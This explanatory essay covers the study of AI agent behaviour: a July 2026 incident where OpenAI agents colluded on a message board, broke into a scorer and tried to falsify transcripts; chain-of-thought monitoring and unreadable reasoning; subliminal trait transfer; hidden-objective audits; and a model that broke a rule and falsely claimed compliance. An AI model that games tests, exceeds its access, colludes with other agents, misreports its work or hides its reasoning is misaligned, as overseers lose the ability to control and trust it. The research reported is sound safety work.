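Humans can understand large groups of fast agents well enough for many purposes. An economist can explain why coffee prices rose after a frost without knowing about any particular purchase. Auditors check a sample of invoices and trust the rest if the sample has no errors. An investigator can likewise explain why most agents behaved as they did without reading every transcript.

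But oversight of a company also relies on the people inside it. An accountant who notices a fraud may refuse to sign the books or may go to the police, and the fraudster has to plan for that. When Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human, they found between three and six, none of which did so. Managers also start with a fair idea of what employees want, such as money, an easy life and the respect of their colleagues, so they know roughly what kind of trouble to look for. The investigators had to infer the agents' goals from the same record they were trying to interpret.

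### Sampling the record

On their first two visits, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much was missing, they drew messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of these messages concerned the attack, and they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and could trace roughly 30%.

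OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. This time the investigators' AI tools matched 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set. A sample of 100 is small enough to check carefully. With one failure in the sample, the true share of untraceable messages is unlikely to be much above 5%.

The larger set of transcripts changed the investigators' account of the incident. Greenblatt says their understanding of what the agents were collectively trying to do "shifted greatly" on the last visit. The earlier transcripts were genuine but a poor sample, so the investigators could have interpreted each one correctly and still misunderstood the incident.

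Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to be attacking mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, so they were looking for another way to get a passing score. Some of the evidence comes from an AI model's analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysis identified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents.

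An agent could have several motives, so the first two figures barely distinguish interest in the scorer from interest in the answers. The model also assigned each agent a main motive, which was the scorer for around 60 agents and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30. If 15 of those 60 actually belonged in the second group, the two groups would be equal. The investigators had no time to check these judgements in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful. The evidence supports a claim about as strong as the investigators' own wording, "seemed primarily motivated".

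### AI models as readers

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read the transcripts. They ran twelve searches through the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. A search worked like this:

1. The model read every part of every transcript and listed the entries that seemed relevant. It explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
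2. Another copy read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, followed some of them up in the transcripts, and wrote a report.
3. The investigators read what they could of the reports and checked the most important claims against the original text.

The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators used about $400,000 in computing credits. They say the work would have been "completely infeasible" by hand in the time available.

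They also found the readers unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten hits, and at least four were wrong. The share of agents that showed a clear interest in falsifying their transcripts also depended on the definition used, at about 20% by a strict standard and about 50% by a looser one.

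More worryingly, the AI readers tended to interpret the agents' behaviour too favourably. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk calls their analysis "very credulous". For example, one agent had described a malicious code change in innocent-sounding terms. The first AI reader didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second said the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, because other agents on the message board had approved it. A human reader would probably have noticed that those agents had no authority to approve anything.

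### Who checks the readers?

Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation. It accounted for about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. Another model could check its work, but then somebody would have to check that model.

People can sometimes break this regress, because checking a claim often takes less work than finding it. If an AI reader quotes a passage as evidence that an agent planned to cheat, a person can look it up in a few minutes. But no single passage can confirm a claim that no agent planned to deceive a human.

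Random checks help with such negative claims, but only up to a point. Suppose people read 300 of the messages that an AI reader had marked harmless and found nothing wrong. If 1% of all such messages were harmful, the chance of missing every one of them would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so people could be fairly confident that the true rate was below 1%. In a record of 70,000 messages, however, a rate just below 1% would still mean almost 700 harmful ones. If only one message mattered, a sample of 300 would have a 0.4% chance of including it. Sampling can therefore establish what most agents were doing but can easily miss a rare act. Wijk and colleagues accept this when they say that their searches could have missed stronger cases of deception, especially if there were only a few.

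Investigators could also plant examples of misconduct in a record and count how many the reader finds, or compare readers from different companies. These tests would catch carelessness and some shared blind spots. They would be less effective if the reader recognised the planted examples, or for kinds of misconduct that nobody had thought to plant.

Greenblatt believes that the difficulty of overseeing AI agents is growing faster than AI readers' ability to help. This is an informed impression rather than a measured trend, but he gives specific reasons to expect harder cases. Future incidents may involve more agents and more capable ones, and investigators may have stronger grounds to suspect their AI readers of sabotage. Future agents may also stop reasoning in natural language, in which case reading faster would not be enough.

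### Why models think out loud

Chains of thought reveal some of a language model's reasoning partly because the model has to write down intermediate results to solve long problems. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. A result from a late layer cannot return to an early one unless the model writes it down as a token and reads it back in. Suppose a problem takes 40 steps, each depending on the last, and one pass through the layers can do at most eight. The model then needs five passes and has to write down at least four intermediate results.

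The other reason is how the models are trained. Pachocki explains that OpenAI rewards the outcome of a model's reasoning but tries not to supervise the reasoning itself, so the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad idea there. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried penalising a model when its chain of thought revealed that it meant to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped mentioning its intent in the chain of thought.

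*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper co-written by Pachocki and researchers from several rival companies, is cautiously hopeful about using AI reasoning as evidence. It calls AI systems that think in human language a unique opportunity for safety, because people can watch their reasoning for signs that they intend to misbehave.

The July investigation supports that view. The agents took great interest in falsifying the record of their actions, but a search for agents that planned to disguise their reasoning found none. One wondered, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" If the agents believed that nobody would read their thoughts, they had little reason to make those thoughts misleading. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* analyses about 18,000 posts that another group of agents left on a public website. It says that these agents' chains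 of thought, which only OpenAI has, would probably reveal much more about their motives and strategy.

A chain of thought can still misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 in an addition it had done a different way, although it gave that explanation after the answer. Reasoning that a model needs to reach an answer is better evidence of how it got there, because a false intermediate result would tend to make the answer wrong.

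### Three reasons to rely on it less

Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI's ability to rely on chains of thought was "progressively diminishing". His first reason is that models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions, and training a model to write acceptable messages may also teach it to write acceptable-looking thoughts.

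Models are also getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it. This makes a chain of thought less reliable as evidence, because the model may shape it for whoever is reading. OpenAI had previously described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", but its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

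Finally, models can do more without writing any reasoning. If one pass through the layers could fit 20 of the 40 steps instead of eight, the model would need to write down only one intermediate result. This seems the hardest of the three problems to avoid, because it comes from the general improvement that developers are working towards. Careful training might keep the written reasoning honest, but it could not make that reasoning include steps the model no longer needs to write.

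Pachocki thinks these problems could be overcome. He suggests training monitors that have access to a model's activations as well as its text. Natural language autoencoders might provide similar evidence, though they make errors of their own and add much more text to read.

### Text that nobody can follow

Some published chains of thought are already hard to read. The July agents often wrote in a clipped style, as in "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." A reader can work out what this means if they know that agents were asking one another to risk failing their own tasks for the benefit of the group. The investigators could not make sense of other passages, and they left one out of their report because they were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it.

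Stranger examples come from OpenAI's earlier model o3. In 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI published excerpts from its reasoning in which it used ordinary words such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "watchers" with no obvious meaning. The excerpts do not show whether the words had acquired a private meaning or were just noise.

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose looked for illegible text in the reasoning of 14 models. Most of those trained by reinforcement learning sometimes wrote passages that neither people nor AI monitors could follow, then returned to clear language for the answer. These passages were more common on harder questions. When Jose made models answer using only the readable parts of their reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%, so the unreadable parts seemed to help the models answer correctly.

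But when the same model tried a question several times, its less readable attempts were no more likely to succeed. This suggests that the strange text isn't an efficient private language, which one would expect to help. The text might be a harmless habit left over from training, or filler that gives the model more passes through its layers. In either case, deleting it could still lower accuracy, because the model would have to continue from unfamiliar, broken text. Jose's results therefore show that outcome-based training can make reasoning unreadable, but not that the unreadable parts contain concepts people lack.

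### Reasoning without text

Text is a narrow channel for a model's thoughts. If a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token conveys at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000). A layer with 4,000 activations of 16 bits each can hold up to 64,000 bits. A model uses only part of that capacity, but the difference gives developers a reason to let it pass activations along directly instead of turning them into words.

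In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested a method called Coconut that lets a model reason without writing out each step. They fed the activations from a small model's last layer back in as its next input, without choosing a token in between. On logic puzzles that required planning, the model got 97% right, compared with about 78% when it reasoned in text. On school mathematics it did worse, scoring 34% with Coconut and 43% with text. The advantage on the puzzles seemed to come from keeping several possible next steps open at once, instead of committing to one as a written chain must.

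*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) describes a related design, the looped transformer, which sends tokens through the same block of layers several times before producing any text. Each pass can continue the reasoning, but the model produces nothing readable between passes. Researchers call the signals passed from one loop to the next "neuralese". According to Kahn, studies have found that such models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing, so companies have a strong commercial reason to use them.

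OpenAI uses looping in part of Astra. Pachocki says the company limited it to keep the model's reasoning readable, and he expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to the design. Several safety experts told Kahn that they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and called for an industry standard with precise technical requirements. His argument has some merit, because without a standard, a company that kept its models' reasoning in text would be at a disadvantage to companies that didn't.

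The reasoning could still be studied if the text were removed, because a developer could save the activations. Hao's group was able to read some of theirs. For a question about running three sprints of 60 metres, three times a week, they converted an intermediate state into its most likely tokens and found "180" and "9". Both are sensible partial results (3 × 60 and 3 × 3). They suggest that the model was considering two ways of doing the calculation at once, which a person can easily understand.

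That example was a short calculation by a small model, and people already had names for its intermediate steps. A long argument passed along in activations might contain steps that people have no names for. It would be much more likely to contain xeno-representations than the July transcripts, though nobody has shown that it would contain any. The existing problem of volume would also get worse, because investigators would have to translate thousands of numbers at every step before a human or machine could start reading.

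Wijk and colleagues reconstructed the main events involving the July agents and found probable reasons for what most of the agents they examined did. They did not explain the mechanism, and without access to the main model they could not test their account by predicting the model's behaviour or intervening on it. The limits they met were practical ones of time, volume, missing data and unreliable help.

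## Traits that copies of a model pass on through meaningless data

Nearly all the agents in the July 2026 incident ran on the same model, yet they shared discoveries by writing messages, which investigators could later read. Copies of a model can also influence one another through training, and people who read the training data may find no sign of that influence. In 2025 researchers showed that one copy could pass a liking for owls to another through lists of numbers.

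### What copying allows

In 2022 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton distinguished mortal from immortal computation. Ordinary software is immortal because the same program or weights can run on another machine after the first one breaks. Hinton also considered hardware in which each device would learn weights suited to its own irregularities. Those weights would be useless on any other device, so the computation "dies with the hardware" (quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, 2024). Brains are mortal in this sense. When mortal hardware fails, its knowledge and quirks are lost, according to *Mortal Computation* (2023).

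A thousand copies of a model can start from exactly the same point, run at once and merge what they learn. Suppose each copy reads a different book and calculates how that book would change every weight. A training program can average these changes and apply the result to every copy, so the copies stay identical and each learns something from all the books. Developers train large models in much the same way. Nobody can duplicate a brain, so a thousand people would have to tell one another what they had read.

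Developers also train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. This is called distillation. Companies use it to pass abilities from one generation of models to the next and to make smaller, cheaper models. The owl experiments revealed a side effect of distillation.

### Numbers from a model that loves owls

Alex Cloud and colleagues released their results in July 2025 under the title *Subliminal Learning*, and the journal *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, which many researchers have since repeated:

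1. A system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, tells the teacher that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues thousands of number sequences.
3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. Researchers train the student on the remaining sequences. The student starts with the same weights as the teacher but never sees the instruction about owls.
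5. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) includes some of the data from its own version of the experiment. A teacher model with a preference for owls was asked to continue the sequence 817, 53, 29, 751, 372, and it added 43, 19, 582, 291, 857.

Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits* reports that students in the original study named owls over 60% of the time after training on such numbers, up from about 12%. Numbers from a teacher without the owl prompt produced no comparable change, so training on numbers alone does not explain the increase. Traits also passed through computer code and written solutions to maths problems.

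Cloud's group then used a teacher that gave harmful answers. Its students gave harmful answers too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, as Nature Asia reports. Hughes took the title of a news story, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, from one student's advice. Data from control teachers had almost no such effect.

In the most revealing control, the teacher and student had different base models, and the traits mostly failed to transfer. They did transfer between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights. If the numbers had contained a hidden description of owls, a different model should have been able to learn from it too. Language models also failed to identify the animal when the researchers put the number data in their prompts, so the student had to train on the numbers to be affected.

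### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher then changes slightly. One small training step on the teacher's outputs will move the student towards the teacher or, at worst, sideways, whatever the inputs are.

The proof is short for a model whose output is a single number. Let δ be the list of changes to the teacher's weights. For a given input, let g be the list of rates at which the output changes as each weight changes. For small changes,

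teacher's output − student's output ≈ g · δ.

Training nudges each of the student's weights in proportion to this difference and to that weight's effect on the output. With a learning rate η,

step = η (g · δ) g.

To see whether the step points towards the teacher, multiply it by δ:

step · δ = η (g · δ)² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. The square is zero only when the teacher's changes don't affect its output for that input. If the teacher acquired its trait through a small training step, a student that moves in the same direction also acquires a little of the trait.

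Suppose a model has two weights, a and b. Its preference for owls is 2a + b, and the number it writes is a − b. The teacher and student both start with a = 1 and b = 1, so each has an owl preference of 3 and writes the number 0.

- Training the teacher to like owls raises a to 1.2 and b to 1.1. Its liking rises to 3.5, and the number it writes becomes 0.1.
- The student trains only to write 0.1. Raising a and lowering b both help, so with η = 0.5 its weights become 1.05 and 0.95.
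- The student now writes 0.1, and its liking for owls is 2 × 1.05 + 0.95, or 3.05.

The student's second weight moved away from the teacher's, but the step as a whole was in the right direction, since 0.05 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 0.1 is positive. The student gained a tenth of the teacher's extra liking for owls. If it also had to match a second output, a + b, it could recover both of the teacher's weights and therefore the whole trait.

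If a different base model outputs b − a, training it to produce 0.1 lowers a to 0.95 and raises b to 1.05, which reduces its liking for owls to 2.95. The same data have the opposite effect because the weights affect this model's output differently.

The theorem covers one small training step, whereas real training takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps are not guaranteed to keep moving the student towards the teacher. A larger change in the teacher makes its outputs more distinctive at first, but it can reduce the share of that change the student can recover.

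Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied another of Cloud's experiments over many training steps. A small network had ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs that stood for nothing. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits using only the first ten. The student had the same starting weights and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs on random noise alone. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that the two kinds of output affect each other only through the layers they share.

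On 78% of steps, training moved the student slightly toward better digit recognition. The cosine of the angle between the direction of training and the direction that improved digit recognition averaged 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. When Kitkana and Arora removed this component, the student's accuracy fell to 10%, but it matched the three extra outputs as well as before.

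The theorem does not fully explain the owl experiment, because the teacher's weights had not changed. The teacher differed from the student only in having an extra instruction. Cloud's group also got the effect with teachers whose weights had changed through training, but most later studies have used instructions, so their results need a further explanation.

### What carries the signal

In an early proposal from 2025, Amir Zur and colleagues suggested that some words and numbers are entangled, so a model that becomes more likely to output "owl" also becomes more likely to output "087". Simon Schrodi and colleagues then showed that the transfer worked without the entangled tokens. They traced it to a few places in the data where teacher models with different animal preferences would have produced different digits. This finding locates the signal but doesn't explain how those digits give a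 student model a preference for owls.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The researchers found that telling a model to love an animal acts much like adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to its activations. The addition makes the model talk about the animal and slightly changes which digits it writes. A student model that learns to write those digits learns a similar addition, which also affects what it says about animals.

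When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, its students acquired almost none of the trait. When they undid the corresponding change in a trained student, more than half of the effect disappeared. The account also predicts which traits will not transfer. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs directly to the model did not make it prefer those animals, and students didn't learn to prefer them from numbers either.

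Hadley and Gultepe got a different result with other models. Training a steering vector on a teacher's numbers worked very well when they had biased the teacher with such a vector, but failed when they had used an instruction instead. The single-vector explanation therefore seems largely right for the main model that Blank and colleagues studied but may not hold for all models.

The two groups agree that the link between the animal and the digits has little to do with meaning. An example of a meaningful link would be a cat-loving model writing more nines because cats have nine lives. To test for meaningless links, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights, which should drown out meaningful links and add meaningless ones, and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. This shows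 that noise can matter, but they caution that it doesn't show noise is the main cause in an ordinary model.

### When traits fail to transfer

The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues studied students trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additions to them. Before training, the model Qwen named wolves 8.9% of the time. With Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing, the best student of a teacher that favored wolves named them 50.4% of the time. When the researchers left the prompt out of the test, the figure was 12.9%. Students trained and tested with a prompt that called them ChatGPT named wolves up to 97.9% of the time. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the effect disappeared.

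The digit-recognising students learned without LoRA, so the conclusion that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA is too strong. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) also reports stronger transfer from training only the table that turns tokens into vectors, again without LoRA. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how its service trained the students in the original experiments.

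Results can conflict even for the same model. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe report that their Llama 3.1 student models named the target animal almost every time. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as much data and different settings, but nobody has shown which difference was responsible.

Traits can sometimes pass between models that don't share a starting point. Hu and colleagues cite work by Andrew Draganov and colleagues, who found transfer between different models when the teacher answered a broad range of questions instead of only continuing numbers. Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues gave different models the same trait by selecting examples from an existing dataset. Such data may rely on associations that many models share. Using an unrelated model as the student therefore reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

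### Getting the model to name the trait

People cannot find the owl by reading the numbers, but the model that wrote them can help. Hu and colleagues looked for the system prompt that makes a given set of data least surprising to the model. In symbols, they searched for the prompt s that makes this quantity small:

average of −log p(y | x, s)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the answer y, given the question x and the prompt s. With enough data, the teacher's real prompt should give the lowest value. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, predicting heads with 60% probability gives an average surprise of 0.673, while predicting it with 50% gives 0.693.

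There are too many possible prompts to try them all, so the researchers gradually adjusted a list of numbers until it worked as a prompt, then asked the model to repeat its system prompt in words. They built the answer one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that best predicted the data. Of 20 recovered prompts, 18 named the right animal. One described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". Seven standard prompt-search methods never named the right animal.

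The method worked even on data that failed to change the student, so the data contained the information whether or not the student learned from it. The method was less reliable when the teacher's bias came from a steering vector instead of a prompt. The tests also mostly concerned favourite animals. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues regard such traits as simplistic, and more complex ones may be harder to describe in a few sentences.

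### Meaningless data with a short explanation

The number sequences are more like a list of corrections to a book than a private machine language that people could never learn. Each correction gives only the page, the line and the new letter, so the list has no message of its own to translate. It works only on the right edition and would spoil any other. Cloud's group found that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed most of the signal, so a simple dictionary from numbers to animals would not work.

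The teacher and student share the same accidental links between animals and digits, and when the student learns to copy the teacher's digits, it also changes whatever else depends on the same weights. A reader can follow the two-weight example of this in a few minutes. So people can understand how such an exchange works even if they can't read what the models exchange.

A short general explanation does not explain why a teacher model with a preference for owls writes one digit more often than another. Hadley and Gultepe suggest that if the relevant links are noise, they may have no explanation much shorter than the model's weights. This matters little for most purposes, but it matters more for predicting which traits a new dataset will transmit, because that depends on the details. Pierucci and colleagues warn that xeno-representations might spread among agents, but people could name every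 trait in these experiments.

### Comparing a copy with its original

Copying lets traits spread between models, but it also makes models easier to study. Researchers can keep the original model, train a copy and compare the two, whereas a psychologist studying how a book changed someone has no copy of that person who didn't read it. Researchers can also rerun the training with one change. Nief and colleagues switched the trained additions on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, which recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. Switching them on everywhere except at that word removed the effect.

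Comparing a model with its original can reveal a trait that nobody knew to look for. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a test on a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on numbers. The researchers gave both models 10,000 unrelated texts and subtracted one model's activations from the other's at the first five tokens. They then converted the average difference into words, which included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". However, mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed such traces, so the method may work less well on commercial models, which train on a wide range of material.

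Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, train several copies of the original model instead of one, each on a dataset that a suspect teacher produced for a different task. They then look for a change in the weights that is nearly the same in every copy. A trait should leave such a change because the teacher has it in every task, whereas abilities matter more in some tasks than in others.

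Suppose three copies move by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in the direction of a trait, and by 5, 10 and 15 in the direction of some ability. The average change is ten times as large for the ability, but dividing each average by its variance gives 150 for the trait and 0.6 for the ability, so the trait scores much higher. Exaggerating the change the method found made a model bring up the animal in unrelated conversations, and removing it suppressed its preference for the animal with little loss of skill. However, the method returns a direction even when there is no trait to find, and it would miss a trait that affected some tasks much more than others.

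Such comparisons require access to the weights, which companies often keep secret. The copies must also be exact. Companies often store weights with fewer digits to save memory, and *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) reports that this can alter a subliminally learned preference. But when a million users have exact copies of one model, researchers who find a fault in their own copy know that all the others have it too, which they could not assume about a million people.

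Researchers can now often predict whether a simple trait will transfer, prevent the transfer, and describe much of the mechanism, although they disagree about how much of it a single vector explains. A teacher model that writes numbers has no evident reason for passing on its preference for owls, so there may be no reasons for humans to understand. The remaining obstacles are practical. Experiments conflict, some model weights are secret, and researchers have tested their methods mainly on preferences for animals.

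## Finding out what a model is trying to do

Researchers chose the preference for owls, and it did no harm. An advanced AI's goals could shape almost everything it did, and perhaps nobody would have chosen them. Yet a system with a single goal might be easier to understand than a person. Someone playing chess against a friend may want to win, but also to try a new opening, finish before dinner or spare the friend's feelings. A chess program only tries to win, so its opponent never has to wonder about its motives.

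### Predicting the result but not the moves

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and the state of every part. The design stance assumes that a thing will work as its makers intended, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at seven. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent:

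1. Work out what it ought to believe, given what it can observe.
2. Work out what it ought to want.
3. Predict that it will do whatever would best achieve those wants if those beliefs were true.

One of Dennett's examples was a chess computer. Hardly anyone could predict its moves from its wiring, but any player can predict that it will take an undefended queen. Dennett held that if the intentional stance reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the system really has beliefs and desires, whatever it is made of.

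The stance is useful even when the moves are unpredictable. In 2008 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of playing the chess champion Garry Kasparov. A weaker player cannot reliably predict Kasparov's moves but can say that he will probably win. If she has a 60% chance of guessing each of a stronger opponent's moves, her chance of guessing forty in a row is 0.6⁴⁰, or about one in 750 million. But if he is rated 400 Elo points above her, she can expect him to score about 91% of the available points.

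Knowing the result in advance is less reassuring when an agent could do harm in reaching it. An agent whose goal is to pass a test may solve the problems, or it may break into another company to find out how the scorer works, as OpenAI's agents apparently did in July 2026.

Yampolskiy turned this uncertainty about methods into a general claim in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). According to the definition that *On Controllability of AI* repeats, people cannot precisely and consistently predict which actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know its final goals. He offers a proof by contradiction:

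1. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the supposition is false.

The contradiction arises only if the person can predict every decision. Someone who predicted 99 decisions out of 100 might still do far worse than the system on the hundredth. The third step also assumes that the person has no help. An engineer could run a copy of the system on the same input and see its decision in advance, without becoming any smarter. The proof also concerns decisions, whereas the chess player predicts a result. Yampolskiy accepts that people may predict such a system better than chance, and expects prediction to be hardest for superintelligent systems in unfamiliar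 domains.

### A model with a hidden objective

A chess player can use the intentional stance because she knows her opponent's goal. AlphaZero's programmers set its goal, but a language model's goals are harder to establish. Training rewards behaviour, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour. For example, a model whose goal was to help its users would act like one whose goal was to get high marks, as long as helpful answers got the highest marks.

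In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether investigators could discover a goal of the second kind. Developers often use a reward model, a separate model that marks answers during training in place of human raters. Marks's group trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models would mark highly, even when this made its answers worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the two stages of training:

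- The model first read invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. One was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Another was a dislike of advising people to see a doctor.
- Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why it did so.

As a test, Marks's group left the other five biases out of the second stage. The model acted on those too, which suggests that it had learned a general aim rather than just 47 separate habits.

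Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three could examine its weights and search its training data, while the fourth could only chat with it. The first three found the objective, one in about 90 minutes, and the fourth did not. The successful teams provoked odd behaviour, looked for suspicious features with a sparse autoencoder, and searched the data until they found the documents about reward models.

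Access to the training data made the task much easier than it might be in practice. A search for "reward model" would lead to the fictional study, but a goal that arose by accident might have no document describing it. The experiment showed that people can find a planted goal if they have the material used to plant it.

### Investigating without the training data

In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente's group repeated the investigation with AI agents in place of the human teams. Some of the agents could use a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which translates activations into text. The researchers trained the NLA on general text that did not include the fictional study. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it did not know about the 2025 experiment. To succeed, an agent had to report that the model knew its odd habits exploited the biases of reward models, and listing the habits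 alone was not enough.

Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs without access to the training data. Agents without an NLA succeeded in under 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and translated the model's internal states while the model wrote the answer. The translations described the chocolate as an instance of known reward model biases. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the chocolate with the other habits.

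If each run independently had a 13% chance of success, repeating the investigation twenty times would raise the chance of at least one success to about 94%. But only two or three of the twenty reports would typically be right, and the auditors of a real model would have to work out which ones. Fraser-Taliente's group could mark the reports because it knew the correct answer from the start.

The NLA also started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had already learned about the fictional study. Its success shows that it could recover something the model had learned from a description in words. A goal that nobody had described to the model might be harder to translate. The results also depended on the layer. An NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while one trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not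 what they had in common.

Agents that could search all the training data did worse than agents that could search only the documents from the first stage. The agents with full access seemed to expect a bad motive to come from the later training, so they mostly looked there and missed the study. People could easily make the same mistake, since it's reasonable to guess that goals come from later training.

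A less artificial case comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. The instructions for one task forbade macros, which are stored shortcuts in a program. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program declaring that it had not. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the translations described this line as a way to mislead whatever was grading the work, although the model had not written that this was its aim. Nobody had planted this motive, but it is a familiar one, and a person could infer it from what the model did without needing a translation.

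### Do models have consistent preferences?

An investigator who looks for a model's hidden goal assumes the model has one. It might instead have no lasting goals and respond to each prompt in whatever way its training makes likely. One way to check is to ask the model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and see whether its choices are consistent with one another.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 language models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented pairs in both orders, since a model may favour whichever option comes first. They then gave each outcome x an average value μₓ and an amount of variation σₓ, and adjusted these numbers until the following formula fitted the model's choices:

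P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μ_y) / √(σₓ² + σ_y²))

Φ turns the result into a probability. If x is worth 1, y is worth 0 and both have a σ of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose x about 92% of the time.

If a model prefers a parrot to a bicycle, the bicycle to a piano and the piano to the parrot, its preferences form a circle and cannot be ranked. A model that chose at random would produce such a circle in a quarter of all sets of three options. Mazeika's group found that the rate fell steadily as models became more capable, and was below 1% in the largest models tested. The group concludes that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense", and reports that some models valued their own existence above human well-being.

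Later work supports the basic observation. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to seven newer models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. But as the title indicates, a preference that a model states when choosing between two options may not act as an incentive when it is working on a task. People also give consistent answers to questionnaires about values they seldom act on.

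A single ranking may not best describe the choices either. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies a stricter test than looking for circles. If a model chooses tea over coffee 70% of the time and coffee over water 80% of the time, it should choose tea over water at least 80% of the time. A figure of 60% would break this rule without creating a circle. Every model tested broke the rule on every dataset, by more than a single ranking with the same random variation in every outcome would predict.

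Mazeika's formula lets the amount of variation differ between outcomes, so it can break the rule too. If the value a model gives to tea varies widely while the values it gives to coffee and water stay almost fixed, the model will nearly always choose coffee over water but will choose tea over water only a little more than half the time. The stricter test therefore rules out the simplest version of a single ranking but not every version. The title's alternative, that a model has several rankings, would make the model more like a person whose priorities change with the situation, and the intentional stance would be harder to apply because one would have to know which ranking it was using.

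### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

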